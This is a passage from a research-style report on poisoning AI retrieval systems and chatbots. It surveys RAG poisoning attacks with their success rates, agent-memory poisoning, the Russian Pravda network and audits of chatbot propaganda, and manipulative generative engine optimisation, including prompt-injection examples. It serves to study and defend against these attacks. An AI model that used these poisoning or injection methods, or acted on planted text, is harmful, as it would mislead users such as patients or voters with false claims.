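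The researchers used two collections of Wikipedia passages, with 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and one of 8.8 million texts from web pages. For each collection, they picked 100 questions with definite answers, chose a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. They assumed an attacker who could not see the collection, the retrieval software or the model. Across eight models, including GPT-4, the system gave the chosen wrong answer 88 to 99 per cent of the time.

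Testing each part of the planted text alone showed that both conditions matter. When the researchers planted only copies of the question, the software always retrieved them, but the model gave the chosen answer at most 6 per cent of the time. The false passage alone succeeded for 57 per cent of questions on the web collection, 69 per cent on Natural Questions and 100 per cent on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Writing an ordinary false article without knowing the question is closer to planting the false passage alone.

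The main results overstate how easily a few texts can outweigh good evidence. The researchers planted five texts and the software retrieved only five, so the model usually had nothing genuine to read. When the software retrieved 50 texts, about a tenth of them planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41 per cent. That is still high, although many of the genuine texts may not have addressed the question.

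The attack was also very narrow. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the planted texts came up for 0.3 per cent of them and changed none of the answers. A hospital that tested its system on a random sample of questions would probably miss an attack like this.

### Attacks with a single document

Planting five texts for every question takes work and may attract attention, so researchers looked for ways to succeed with one. CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest finding. AuthChain, which Chang, Li and colleagues describe in *One Shot Dominance*, supports the false claim with invented evidence and an appeal to authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three, uses a longer story in which new events overturned the old answer and several institutions now accept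 the new one. Such a story would be hard to spot in medicine, where guidelines do change and a model should prefer the current ones.

Lu and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 questions from each of three datasets, planting one document per question. They used four fairly small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the range of success rates across the four models. The CorruptRAG figures are for the stronger of its two versions.

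| Dataset | Genuine passages in the collection | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | AuthChain | ToxicRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 30–46% | 73–77% | 80–83% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 22–46% | 55–63% | 67–70% | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 9,139 | 34–43% | 58–62% | 53–61% | 61–63% |

The collections were so small that on Natural Questions, the 100 planted documents made up nearly half of what the software could retrieve. ToxicRAG did worst on MS-MARCO, where the planted documents competed with the largest amount of genuine text, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

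ToxicRAG's lead over its rivals is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues ran each test once. When they tested one of the models again, under settings they describe as the same, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions was 71 per cent instead of 88, and on the other two datasets it was 10 and 6 points lower. ToxicRAG's lead over the next best attack was never more than 11 points. Still, the experiment shows that one planted document can be enough to mislead a model when the collection is small.

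A planted document can mislead a model without ranking first. On Natural Questions, a planted text ranked first for 90 per cent of questions in the PoisonedRAG test and 47 per cent in the ToxicRAG test, yet ToxicRAG changed far more answers. Rank seems to have mattered less than how convincing the text was.

### Do the results carry over to live search?

An outsider planting texts on the open web rarely knows exactly what people will ask, but may need to know only the subject. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting their texts, the attack still succeeded 79 to 93 per cent of the time. It succeeded 52 to 72 per cent of the time against an agent that wrote its own search queries.

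Getting a new page into the results is harder. Laboratory systems usually rank a fixed collection by similarity alone, while commercial search engines also rank by factors such as a site's reputation, and their results change from day to day. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) avoided this problem in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* by adding text to pages that already ranked well. They studied deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a report with citations.

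The researchers gave three open agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. The agents searched Google through a commercial service. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the addresses they retrieved were on sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit, and the same pages kept coming up for differently worded questions. For each topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that an agent retrieved most often. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending something that doesn't exist, without changing the real page.

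The chance that a report mentions the invented name is the chance that the page comes up, multiplied by the chance that the agent then uses the planted words. For the agent Co-STORM this was

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.31.

The rates for the other two agents were 22 and 37 per cent. The planted words had an advantage because the agents saw only a search snippet of about 25 words from each page. In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and the researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic. The invented name still appeared in 18 to 31 per cent of reports.

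Results varied greatly by topic. The attack failed on weight-loss supplements because the targeted page never appeared in the search results. The researchers suggest that sources such as health authorities' websites dominate those results. They then tried 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and other substances with little reliable evidence behind them. One agent recommended a non-existent compound in 10 per cent of its reports. A medical assistant with live search may therefore be more vulnerable on substances that few reliable sources discuss than on well-documented treatments.

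Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov counted the citations in reports from OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products instead of attacking the products, because an attack would have required publishing false text on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations in Gemini's reports but only 3 of the 748 in OpenAI's. The difference suggests that the choice of sources can greatly reduce the risk, although an agent can also use pages it doesn't cite. Journalists and marketers have tested live chatbots by publishing text for them to find.

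Stronger models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested commercial agents running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers altered real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and put them in private repositories that looked public to the agents. They then asked the agents to research those subjects, without mentioning any dataset.

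The agents retrieved the altered data in 84 per cent of 450 runs. In just under half of all runs, the final report presented the false finding without caveat, and the agents flagged the manipulation in only 6 per cent. GPT-5.5 did best, with false findings in 31 per cent of its reports, compared with 55 per cent for Claude and 62 per cent for Gemini. The experiment can't show how often an agent would come across such a dataset among everything the public uploads.

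Some agents that found both versions of a dataset criticised the genuine one and accepted the fake, so reading more sources did not reliably correct the error. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) introduces *HAE-GEO*, a benchmark designed to measure how often further searching helps an agent recover. In Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment, instructing agents to check where each dataset came from worked better, and no attack fully succeeded against agents given those instructions.

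Researchers have also attacked retrieval systems built for medicine. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reviews several studies in which false documents misled clinical reasoning. Most of these studies assumed that the attacker knew the question. According to the paper, they did so because it is hard to make the software retrieve a planted text reliably and hard to override what the model learned about medicine in training. None of the experiments described above used a collection of legal documents.

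### How does this compare with poisoning the training data?

Retrieval poisoning can work within hours if a search engine indexes the page quickly. It also takes much less text than poisoning the training data, because a planted text only has to be among the few passages the model reads for one question. PoisonedRAG used five texts per question, while Graf and colleagues' 11-point shift in brand preference would have needed roughly 10,000 short comments.

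Deleting the document undoes the damage, but the operator first has to work out which document caused the bad answer. On the open web, somebody may also have copied it to other sites.

### One false file in a private store

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov point out that attacks on retrieval often assume the attacker can add documents to the collection, which is often unrealistic if the collection is private or curated, such as a hospital's own library. But Zou and colleagues note that an employee could add them. A well-meaning member of staff might also upload a false guideline from the web without checking it.

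Once a planted file is in the hospital's collection, it competes with fewer documents than it would on the web, and an attacker can easily predict the staff's questions. Users may also trust the model's answers more because they know that the hospital chose its sources.

### When an agent remembers the false claim

Deleting a document may not be enough if the agent has a memory. Many agents save notes at the end of a session and search them at the start of the next, so that they can recall a user's preferences or the results of earlier work. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes the cycle in two steps:

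*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ) and *c*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁).

After each session, the agent updates its memory with material from the record of everything that happened, including any web pages it read. When the user makes a request in the next session, a search of that memory picks out the relevant notes. Suppose the agent reads the saboteur's page on Monday and saves a note that the two drugs are safe together. If the website deletes the page on Tuesday, the agent can still find the note on Wednesday. The note may not record where the claim came from, and the agent may never search the web for the claim again.

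How likely this is depends on what the agent saves. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve more were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover attacks on memory. *MemPoison* (2026) argues that earlier attacks fail against agents that select what to remember, and aims to design one that gets past this selection.

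Much of this research concerns planted instructions rather than false facts. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes earlier work called Zombie Agents, in which malicious web pages caused searching agents to store instructions that changed their later behaviour. A false drug claim could enter an agent's memory in the same way, and a filter designed to detect instructions would not catch it.

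## Have state influence campaigns changed what chatbots say?

Chatbots have repeated false claims that state influence campaigns invented or spread, and leaked plans suggest that at least one Russian organisation is trying to make them do so. It is harder to show that a campaign's own pages caused a false answer, because the same claims usually appear in many other places. Audits have found chatbots repeating state propaganda in 5 to 33 per cent of answers. The results vary largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as repetition. All the audits tested general chatbots or models on political claims, not specialised systems.

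### Who runs the Pravda network, and who is it for?

Most of the debate concerns the Pravda network. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it. TigerWeb's owner is a web developer named Yevgeny Shevchenko. The EU imposed sanctions on him in July 2025, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

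The network produces no original content. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes about 150 sites that copy from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. A later Dutch investigation counted more than 400 sites, according to NL Times' *Russian disinformation network infects AI chatbots, Dutch investigation finds*. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, studied the German edition and found that 80 per cent of its sources were Telegram channels. Some belonged to state media such as RT, and others were obscure channels with names like "Lame Duck".

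The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024 is an estimate. The American Sunlight Project found that part of the network published an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, and scaled this up to a year. It thought the true number was higher because its sample left out some of the most active sites. Output may have fallen since then, at least in German. NDR counted over 800,000 articles from the German edition in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

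Hardly anyone reads these articles. NewsGuard reported that one of the network's main English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT's site. The network's Telegram channels had 43 followers on average. This small readership is the main reason to think the articles are intended for machines. Other reasons are the sites' poor design and Viginum's finding that the operators optimise them for search engines.

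The inference is plausible but not strong. The network launched in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its operators probably didn't start it with chatbots in mind, though they may have changed their aim since. A publisher would also use search-engine optimisation to reach human readers through Google. A site that copies Telegram posts automatically costs so little to run that its owners might keep it going even if it had no audience.

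NewsGuard also relies on a speech by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia and now makes propaganda there. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, reports that a hack of Dougan's systems revealed who financed him and how much he did for the Russians. The speech shows that a propagandist with Russian backing had the idea of influencing AI this way, but Dougan doesn't run TigerWeb. According to Centrum.cz, a group of Russian exiles that advises Western governments thinks he probably has some part in Pravda's influence on AI.

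### The leaked plan for a German Wikipedia

Leaked chats and project plans from the Social Design Agency are better evidence of intent. The agency is a Russian company that works for Vladimir Putin's presidential administration and ran the Doppelgänger campaign. The German news site t-online reported on screenshots of the leaked material in May 2026. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor who had studied an earlier leak from the agency, had little doubt that the screenshots were genuine.

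One plan from January 2026 describes a German-language copy of Wikipedia with more than 200,000 pages. Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen* reports that the agency wanted the pages to help train AI platforms such as ChatGPT, so that they would draw on Russian disinformation when people asked questions in German. The agency planned to feed about 500 manually edited articles into the site each month. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) describes the 500 as additional pages, so it isn't clear whether the editors would alter existing entries or write new ones. Either way, most of the site would presumably be ordinary encyclopedia text, which would make the false entries harder to notice.

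The documents show what the agency set out to do, but not that any model has used the site. A contractor has good reason to promise its client more than it can deliver, and researchers have found that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Why one audit found 33 per cent and another 5

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. For each claim, its analysts wrote three prompts: a neutral question about the claim, a leading question that assumed it was true, and a "malign" prompt intended to get the chatbot to write misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.2 per cent refuted it, and 18.2 per cent did neither.

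*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October, reported a much lower figure, with chatbots supporting false claims in only 21 of 416 answers (5 per cent). The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on a single day in April 2025. They entered each of 13 prompts four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely matched details found only in Pravda stories, such as particular names and places.

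The two studies are closer on how often chatbots linked to Pravda. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers did so, or 12.4 per cent, and some of those refuted the claim. Alyukov and colleagues found links in 34 answers, or 8 per cent. Fourteen of the 34 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the researchers' own narrow ones, which leaves none for the broad ones. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so the rates were:

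| Prompts | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broad claims | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| Five from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 | 8.8% |
| Five matching Pravda stories | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |

An auditor could therefore have reported a rate of zero or 12.5 per cent for the same chatbots on the same day, depending on the prompts used. The rate also depended on the chatbot. Almost all the links came from Copilot, so around three in ten of its 104 answers must have contained one.

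The wider gap in repeated falsehoods, 33.6 per cent against 5, has several likely causes. One is that NewsGuard's overall figure combines ordinary requests for information with attempts to make a chatbot lie. A chatbot that refuted the false claim in response to every neutral and leading prompt but obeyed every malign one would have scored 33 per cent. That can't be the whole explanation, because six of the ten chatbots gave a false answer when NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

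The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Alyukov's team also ran its test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, which gave the companies time to fix some of the answers. The team used only 13 prompts, and although entering each one 32 times shows how much a chatbot's answers vary, it doesn't make the prompts more representative of what people ask.

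Both studies started from claims that the researchers already knew to be false, so neither rate estimates how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited 92 Pravda articles, so its report goes well beyond its data when it describes 3.6 million as "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems".

### What later audits found

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They took 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran, wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and put the questions to six popular chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. The rate in NewsGuard's 2025 audit was 48 per cent, but that audit used different claims and included malign prompts, so the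 two figures don't show how much chatbots have improved.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which earlier audits had not done. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them, and Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the claims. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links.

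Carl Miller and colleagues at Demos, a British think tank, studied a smaller operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, including a story that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products, and asked five models about them in English, German and French. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6 per cent endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions.

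Miller reports that the answers cited the operation's content through 437 different links, and that 98 per cent of the pages his team checked put no limit on how much text AI crawlers could take. The results may not apply to the products most people use. OpenAI told Euronews that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was available only to developers and had since been retired. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant.

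NDR's journalists counted only how often chatbots named the Pravda network as a source, which happened in 2 of 30 queries. With so few queries, the underlying rate could be from about 1 to 22 per cent.

| Audit | Questions | Systems | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 claims, three prompts each | 10 chatbots | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat | 33.6% |
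| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts | 4 chatbots | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| Miller and others at Demos, 2026 | 50 claims in three languages | 5 models | Endorses the claim or treats it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 claims, two questions each | 6 chatbots | Fails to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |
| NDR, 2026 | 30 queries | Several chatbots | Names Pravda as a source | 2 of 30 |

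### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, and that there is little evidence of grooming. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links in answers to all kinds of prompts, but the links appeared when a prompt asked about details that only Pravda had covered, so the chatbot had nothing better to retrieve. They also argue that Pravda isn't trying to fill data voids, because it copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish instead of concentrating on obscure subjects.

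NewsGuard also thinks data voids matter, but sees them as something propagandists exploit. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor who, according to Russian state media, died in a Russian missile strike in January 2025. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Before the story appeared, the name had referred online to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. A search for the instructor therefore returned little except the false story, and several chatbots repeated it. By contrast, when asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which news organisations had covered in many languages, all the leading chatbots except the Chinese DeepSeek correctly blamed Russian forces.

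The two explanations are compatible. Grooming should work best in a data void, so we'd expect to find Pravda links only in answers to narrow questions whether or not the network is aimed at chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues' result counts against the stronger claim that Pravda has changed what chatbots say about the war in general, but it can't show what the network's owners intend. A publisher that copies everything will fill some voids by accident, and its owners could be content with that.

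NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims. But other researchers have also found that the supply of sources matters. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Journalists at the *Times* of London and researchers at a Nordic disinformation observatory found that chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

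For a specialised system, data voids are the more worrying explanation because they take little effort or skill to fill. A medical assistant that searches the web in Danish has fewer good pages to draw on than one that searches in English, so its makers should test it in Danish.

### Half a million answers a month

American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to estimate how much of this material reaches the public. Its answer is that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" responses about Ukraine each month. With about 450 million people in the EU, that is one response a month for every 900 people. The calculation for each country amounts to

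responses = news visits × share about Ukraine × prompts per visit × share that is Russian-influenced.

The group estimated the number of visits by multiplying the population by the percentage of people who use chatbots for news, which it took from a Reuters Institute survey. This assumes that each of these people visits a chatbot for news once a month. The group acknowledges that the real number is probably higher. Someone who asks about the news every week, for example, makes about four visits a month. However, applying the survey's percentage to the whole population, including small children, raises the estimate slightly.

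The group estimates the share of visits about Ukraine from Google Trends, which measures how popular a search is relative to others. In its example, two topics score 100 and 50, so the less popular one accounts for 50 ÷ 150, or a third, of all searches. This is correct only if people search for no other topics. Leaving topics out of the comparison makes the estimate of Ukraine's share too large, while not counting searches such as "Trump" or "war", some of which are about Ukraine, makes it too small. The method also assumes that people ask chatbots about the same things they search for on Google.

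The group's figures for Germany allow a rough check. It estimates that about 4 per cent of Germans, or 3.3 million people, use chatbots for news, and that chatbots there give 126,710 Russian-influenced responses a month. If 18 per cent of responses about Ukraine are Russian-influenced, the rate the group uses, there would be about 704,000 responses about Ukraine a month, or 0.21 per news user. If a visit averaged three prompts, about 7 per cent of news visits would be about Ukraine. That seems possible for a European country in 2026, but nobody has measured it.

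The number of prompts per visit is an average across all subjects. The group thinks people ask more questions about a complicated subject such as the news, which would make this figure another underestimate. But the calculation counts every prompt in a visit, so if someone asks about Ukraine and then about dinner, it includes both.

The last figure, 18 per cent, is the weakest. It comes from tests by another research group, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which asked several chatbots about the war. The American Sunlight Project first describes it as the rate of Russian-influenced responses, then as Russia's share of the sources that chatbots cite. These are different quantities, and neither is the share of answers that are false, since a chatbot can cite RT to report or refute the Russian government's claims. Researchers' test questions may also lead chatbots to cite more Russian sources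 than the public's questions do.

The estimate falls to 140,000 if the 18 per cent is replaced with the 5 per cent of answers that supported a false claim in Alyukov and colleagues' study. Only 1 per cent of answers in that study used a Pravda link to support a false claim, which would give 28,000. If people instead asked about the news every week, the original 18 per cent would give about two million. The group calls its original estimate a conservative baseline, but it could be too high or too low, so "at least" is not justified. The figure is a rough guess at how often people see an answer that draws on Russian sources, and it is of little use for estimating how many of them end up with a false belief.

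### China, Iran and other governments

There is evidence that chatbots cite most other governments' media, but little evidence that those governments publish with chatbots in mind. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, offers an explanation for the citations that does not involve a campaign. It points out that state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China are free to read, while leading newspapers in democracies are usually behind paywalls or block AI crawlers.

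The evidence on Iran is thin. NewsGuard tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude on ten false claims from early 2026, all from Iranian state-affiliated media or pro-Iranian sources. According to the Italian news site Decode39, Claude cited Iranian state-affiliated media in one case, something NewsGuard had not seen in previous audits. That one citation could easily reflect the sudden increase in news about Iran after its war with the United States began.

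The evidence of influence on what models say is stronger for the Chinese government than for Pravda. Waight and colleagues found large amounts of state-scripted text in Chinese training data, and they also asked models about China's leaders and government in Chinese and English. The answers in Chinese were more favourable, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. But the Chinese government gained this influence by controlling what its citizens can publish and read, which it did long before chatbots existed.

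Governments can also influence the company that makes the chatbot. The researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi tested six chatbots on seven questions about well-known Russian falsehoods. Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, supported the Kremlin's version in six of its seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. In one case, it generated a truthful answer about Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it. Planted web pages can't explain this replacement, and cleaner training data wouldn't prevent it.

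### When did a campaign cause the answer?

Pravda mostly copies claims rather than inventing them, which makes it harder to tell whether it caused a chatbot's false answer. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the Russian claims, citing other propaganda sites instead. At least some of the false answers in NewsGuard's March audit would probably have appeared even without Pravda.

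An invented claim is different, because a chatbot could not repeat it if the campaign hadn't made it up. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fabricated video appeared online in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual assault. More than 850,000 people viewed it on X in its first day, before X suspended the account. Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for fake whistleblower videos, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026).

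The next morning, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. Someone had accused him in a fake video, so an accurate answer had to explain that the accusation was fabricated. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

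Given the timing, the claim must have reached these systems through search or other live data. Storm-1516 was the source of the false answers, but it released the video on X, where voters would see it, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the effect on chatbots may have been an incidental benefit. A hospital assistant with live search would have the same problem on the first day of a false alarm about a drug, because regulators might not yet have published a denial.

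*Russische Medienfälschungen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that an article falsely attributed to the French magazine *Le Point* appeared as true in Google's AI Overview three days after its publication. NewsGuard had counted 906 fake reports in the name of real news organisations, including this one. The campaign exploited the reputation of a source that deserves to rank highly in search results. A false guideline published under a real medical society's name could work the same way.

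None of the audits shows that a campaign has changed a model's weights, although Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* reported NewsGuard's findings as if they showed this. Some of the Pravda pages in Common Crawl may have reached a training set. To find out whether they had any effect, an auditor would have to switch off search and compare the model's answers with those of a model trained without those pages.

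Testing the effect on retrieval is easier. Researchers could save the search results for a set of questions, then have the same model answer from them with and without the campaign's pages. If the false claim disappeared when the pages were removed, the pages caused it. If the model still repeated the claim from another site, the pages weren't necessary. Outsiders can't easily do this with a commercial chatbot, because they don't control its search. A hospital that runs its own retrieval system can use the test to find out whether deleting a suspect document is enough or whether staff also need to look for copies.

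## Who else plants text for AI systems, and does it work?

Companies plant text for AI systems to sell things, and protesters do it to make AI less reliable. Both have changed the answers of assistants that search the web, sometimes within a day. Neither group has been documented changing what a trained model has learned or setting out to corrupt a specialised system. Sellers of health and financial products have an obvious motive to corrupt one, though.

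### From marketing to deceit

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing and placing web pages so that AI assistants find them and recommend what the pages promote. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov credit a 2024 study by Pranjal Aggarwal and others with formalising the idea. The study found that quotations, statistics, citations and an authoritative tone can affect whether a page appears in an answer.

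Some GEO is harmless. A bicycle maker that lists weights and prices in plain text helps both the assistant and the buyer. But the advice to add statistics can easily lead to invented ones. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, had language models rewrite product descriptions using five published GEO methods, then used a program to compare the numbers in each text with the product's specifications. The program flagged all 80 descriptions written with the method that adds statistics, and only six of the other 320.

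Companies also publish "best of" lists with their own product at the top, or pay others to publish such lists without disclosing the payment. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) becomes deceit when a page states something false or hides who paid for it. Some people write instructions to the AI system itself, a technique called prompt injection. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the computer scientist Mark Riedl, as a joke, put a note on his website asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert, and Microsoft's Copilot did.

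### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain heard from a search-optimisation expert that a single blog post could change a chatbot's answers. He spent about 20 minutes writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his own website. It ranked him first, with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist. The others on the list were invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

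Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the page almost word for word, and ChatGPT had picked it up too, but Anthropic's Claude hadn't. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Claude may simply have been slower to find the page.

Hardly anyone had searched for the subject before, so Germain was filling a data void. Katie Notopoulos, a fellow journalist at Business Insider, then published a ranking with herself on top, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributes this mainly to the other pages that by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false.

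Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Google added that its AI Overviews were "99% spam-free", according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*. Even if that is true, the remaining 1 per cent could include a large share of the answers to obscure questions, where planted pages work best.

When Gizmodo repeated the question later, Google's AI Overview said there were no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT dismissed the story as misleading or humorous. The companies may have corrected only the claim that made the news. Germain had also invented traffic officers famous for Hula-Hooping. When his Scientific American interviewer searched for them, the AI Overview described two as real.

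Germain found companies doing the same thing to promote themselves. AI answers repeated one brand's claim that its cannabis gummies had no side effects, and recommended hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and firms selling gold for retirement accounts based on press releases. He also found that reviews of a medical product relied on a fake study that the company behind it had put online.

### How far do such pages move recommendations?

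A promotional page has to reach the assistant and then persuade it. Kong and colleagues tested the second step by inventing 80 brands in obscure product categories and publishing six pages for each, one with the original text and five with rewrites. All six products had the same specifications and almost the same price, so an assistant choosing at random would put each first about 17 per cent of the time.

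They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the page addresses and asked for a ranking. One method, CORE, adds a passage to the description and repeatedly revises that passage according to how a model ranks the result. Its pages came first for 76.3 per cent of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5 per cent on Grok and 66.3 per cent on Gemini. The ChatGPT figure may overstate the method's success, because the researchers had used ChatGPT's own rankings in the last rounds of revision. CORE's rate on ChatGPT also varied between 73.8 and 93.8 per cent depending on the order of the links.

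This kind of writing doesn't work on every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the descriptions as plain text, ranked CORE's versions last on average and most often ranked the original first.

Rewriting a seller's page can also lead AI systems to recommend a flawed product. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 ways of rewriting sellers' pages on 600 recommendation tasks. The largest effect was an increase of 83.2 percentage points in how often flawed products were among the recommendations. Like Kong and colleagues' study, it left out the step in which a search has to find the page.

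Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, studied that step in practice. They paid a Chinese GEO vendor for two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts promoting the same clients. They found 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, which had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but those on Bilibili, the study's main platform, had a median of nine followers.

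The researchers asked nine Chinese and American assistants the kinds of question the articles were written to answer. Between 4.5 and 20 per cent of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure includes only pages by accounts they had identified, while the higher one includes any page that names the client, even genuine coverage.

One campaign had promoted its client, a road-bike brand, in 1,185 articles since June 2024, many of them describing a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers. Baidu's Wenxin assistant repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers, with the client as king, and the brand's ordinary popularity doesn't explain that wording.

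Overall, eight of the assistants named the network's clients in 52 per cent of answers, compared with 68 per cent for leading brands in the same categories. The clients' rate is high for obscure brands, but it doesn't show how often the assistants would have named them anyway. Similar brands that had not paid for promotion would make a better comparison than market leaders. Tang and colleagues also modelled their questions on the articles' titles and, for most of the comparison, chose clients with long campaigns. They call the result an association.

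Cleaner evidence came in March 2026, when China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a generative engine optimisation (GEO) service getting major assistants to recommend an invented product as the best in its category within days. The country's internet regulator then launched a campaign against AI misuse, in which it classed malicious GEO as a form of data poisoning.

Sellers can't count on one page working everywhere, though. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports that four live AI search systems cited very different pages for the same prompts. In the shopping tests of *E-GEO* (2025), a short instruction to flag questionable content made overt manipulation count against the seller. The instruction would presumably be less effective against a false claim in sober prose.

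### Protest by poisoning
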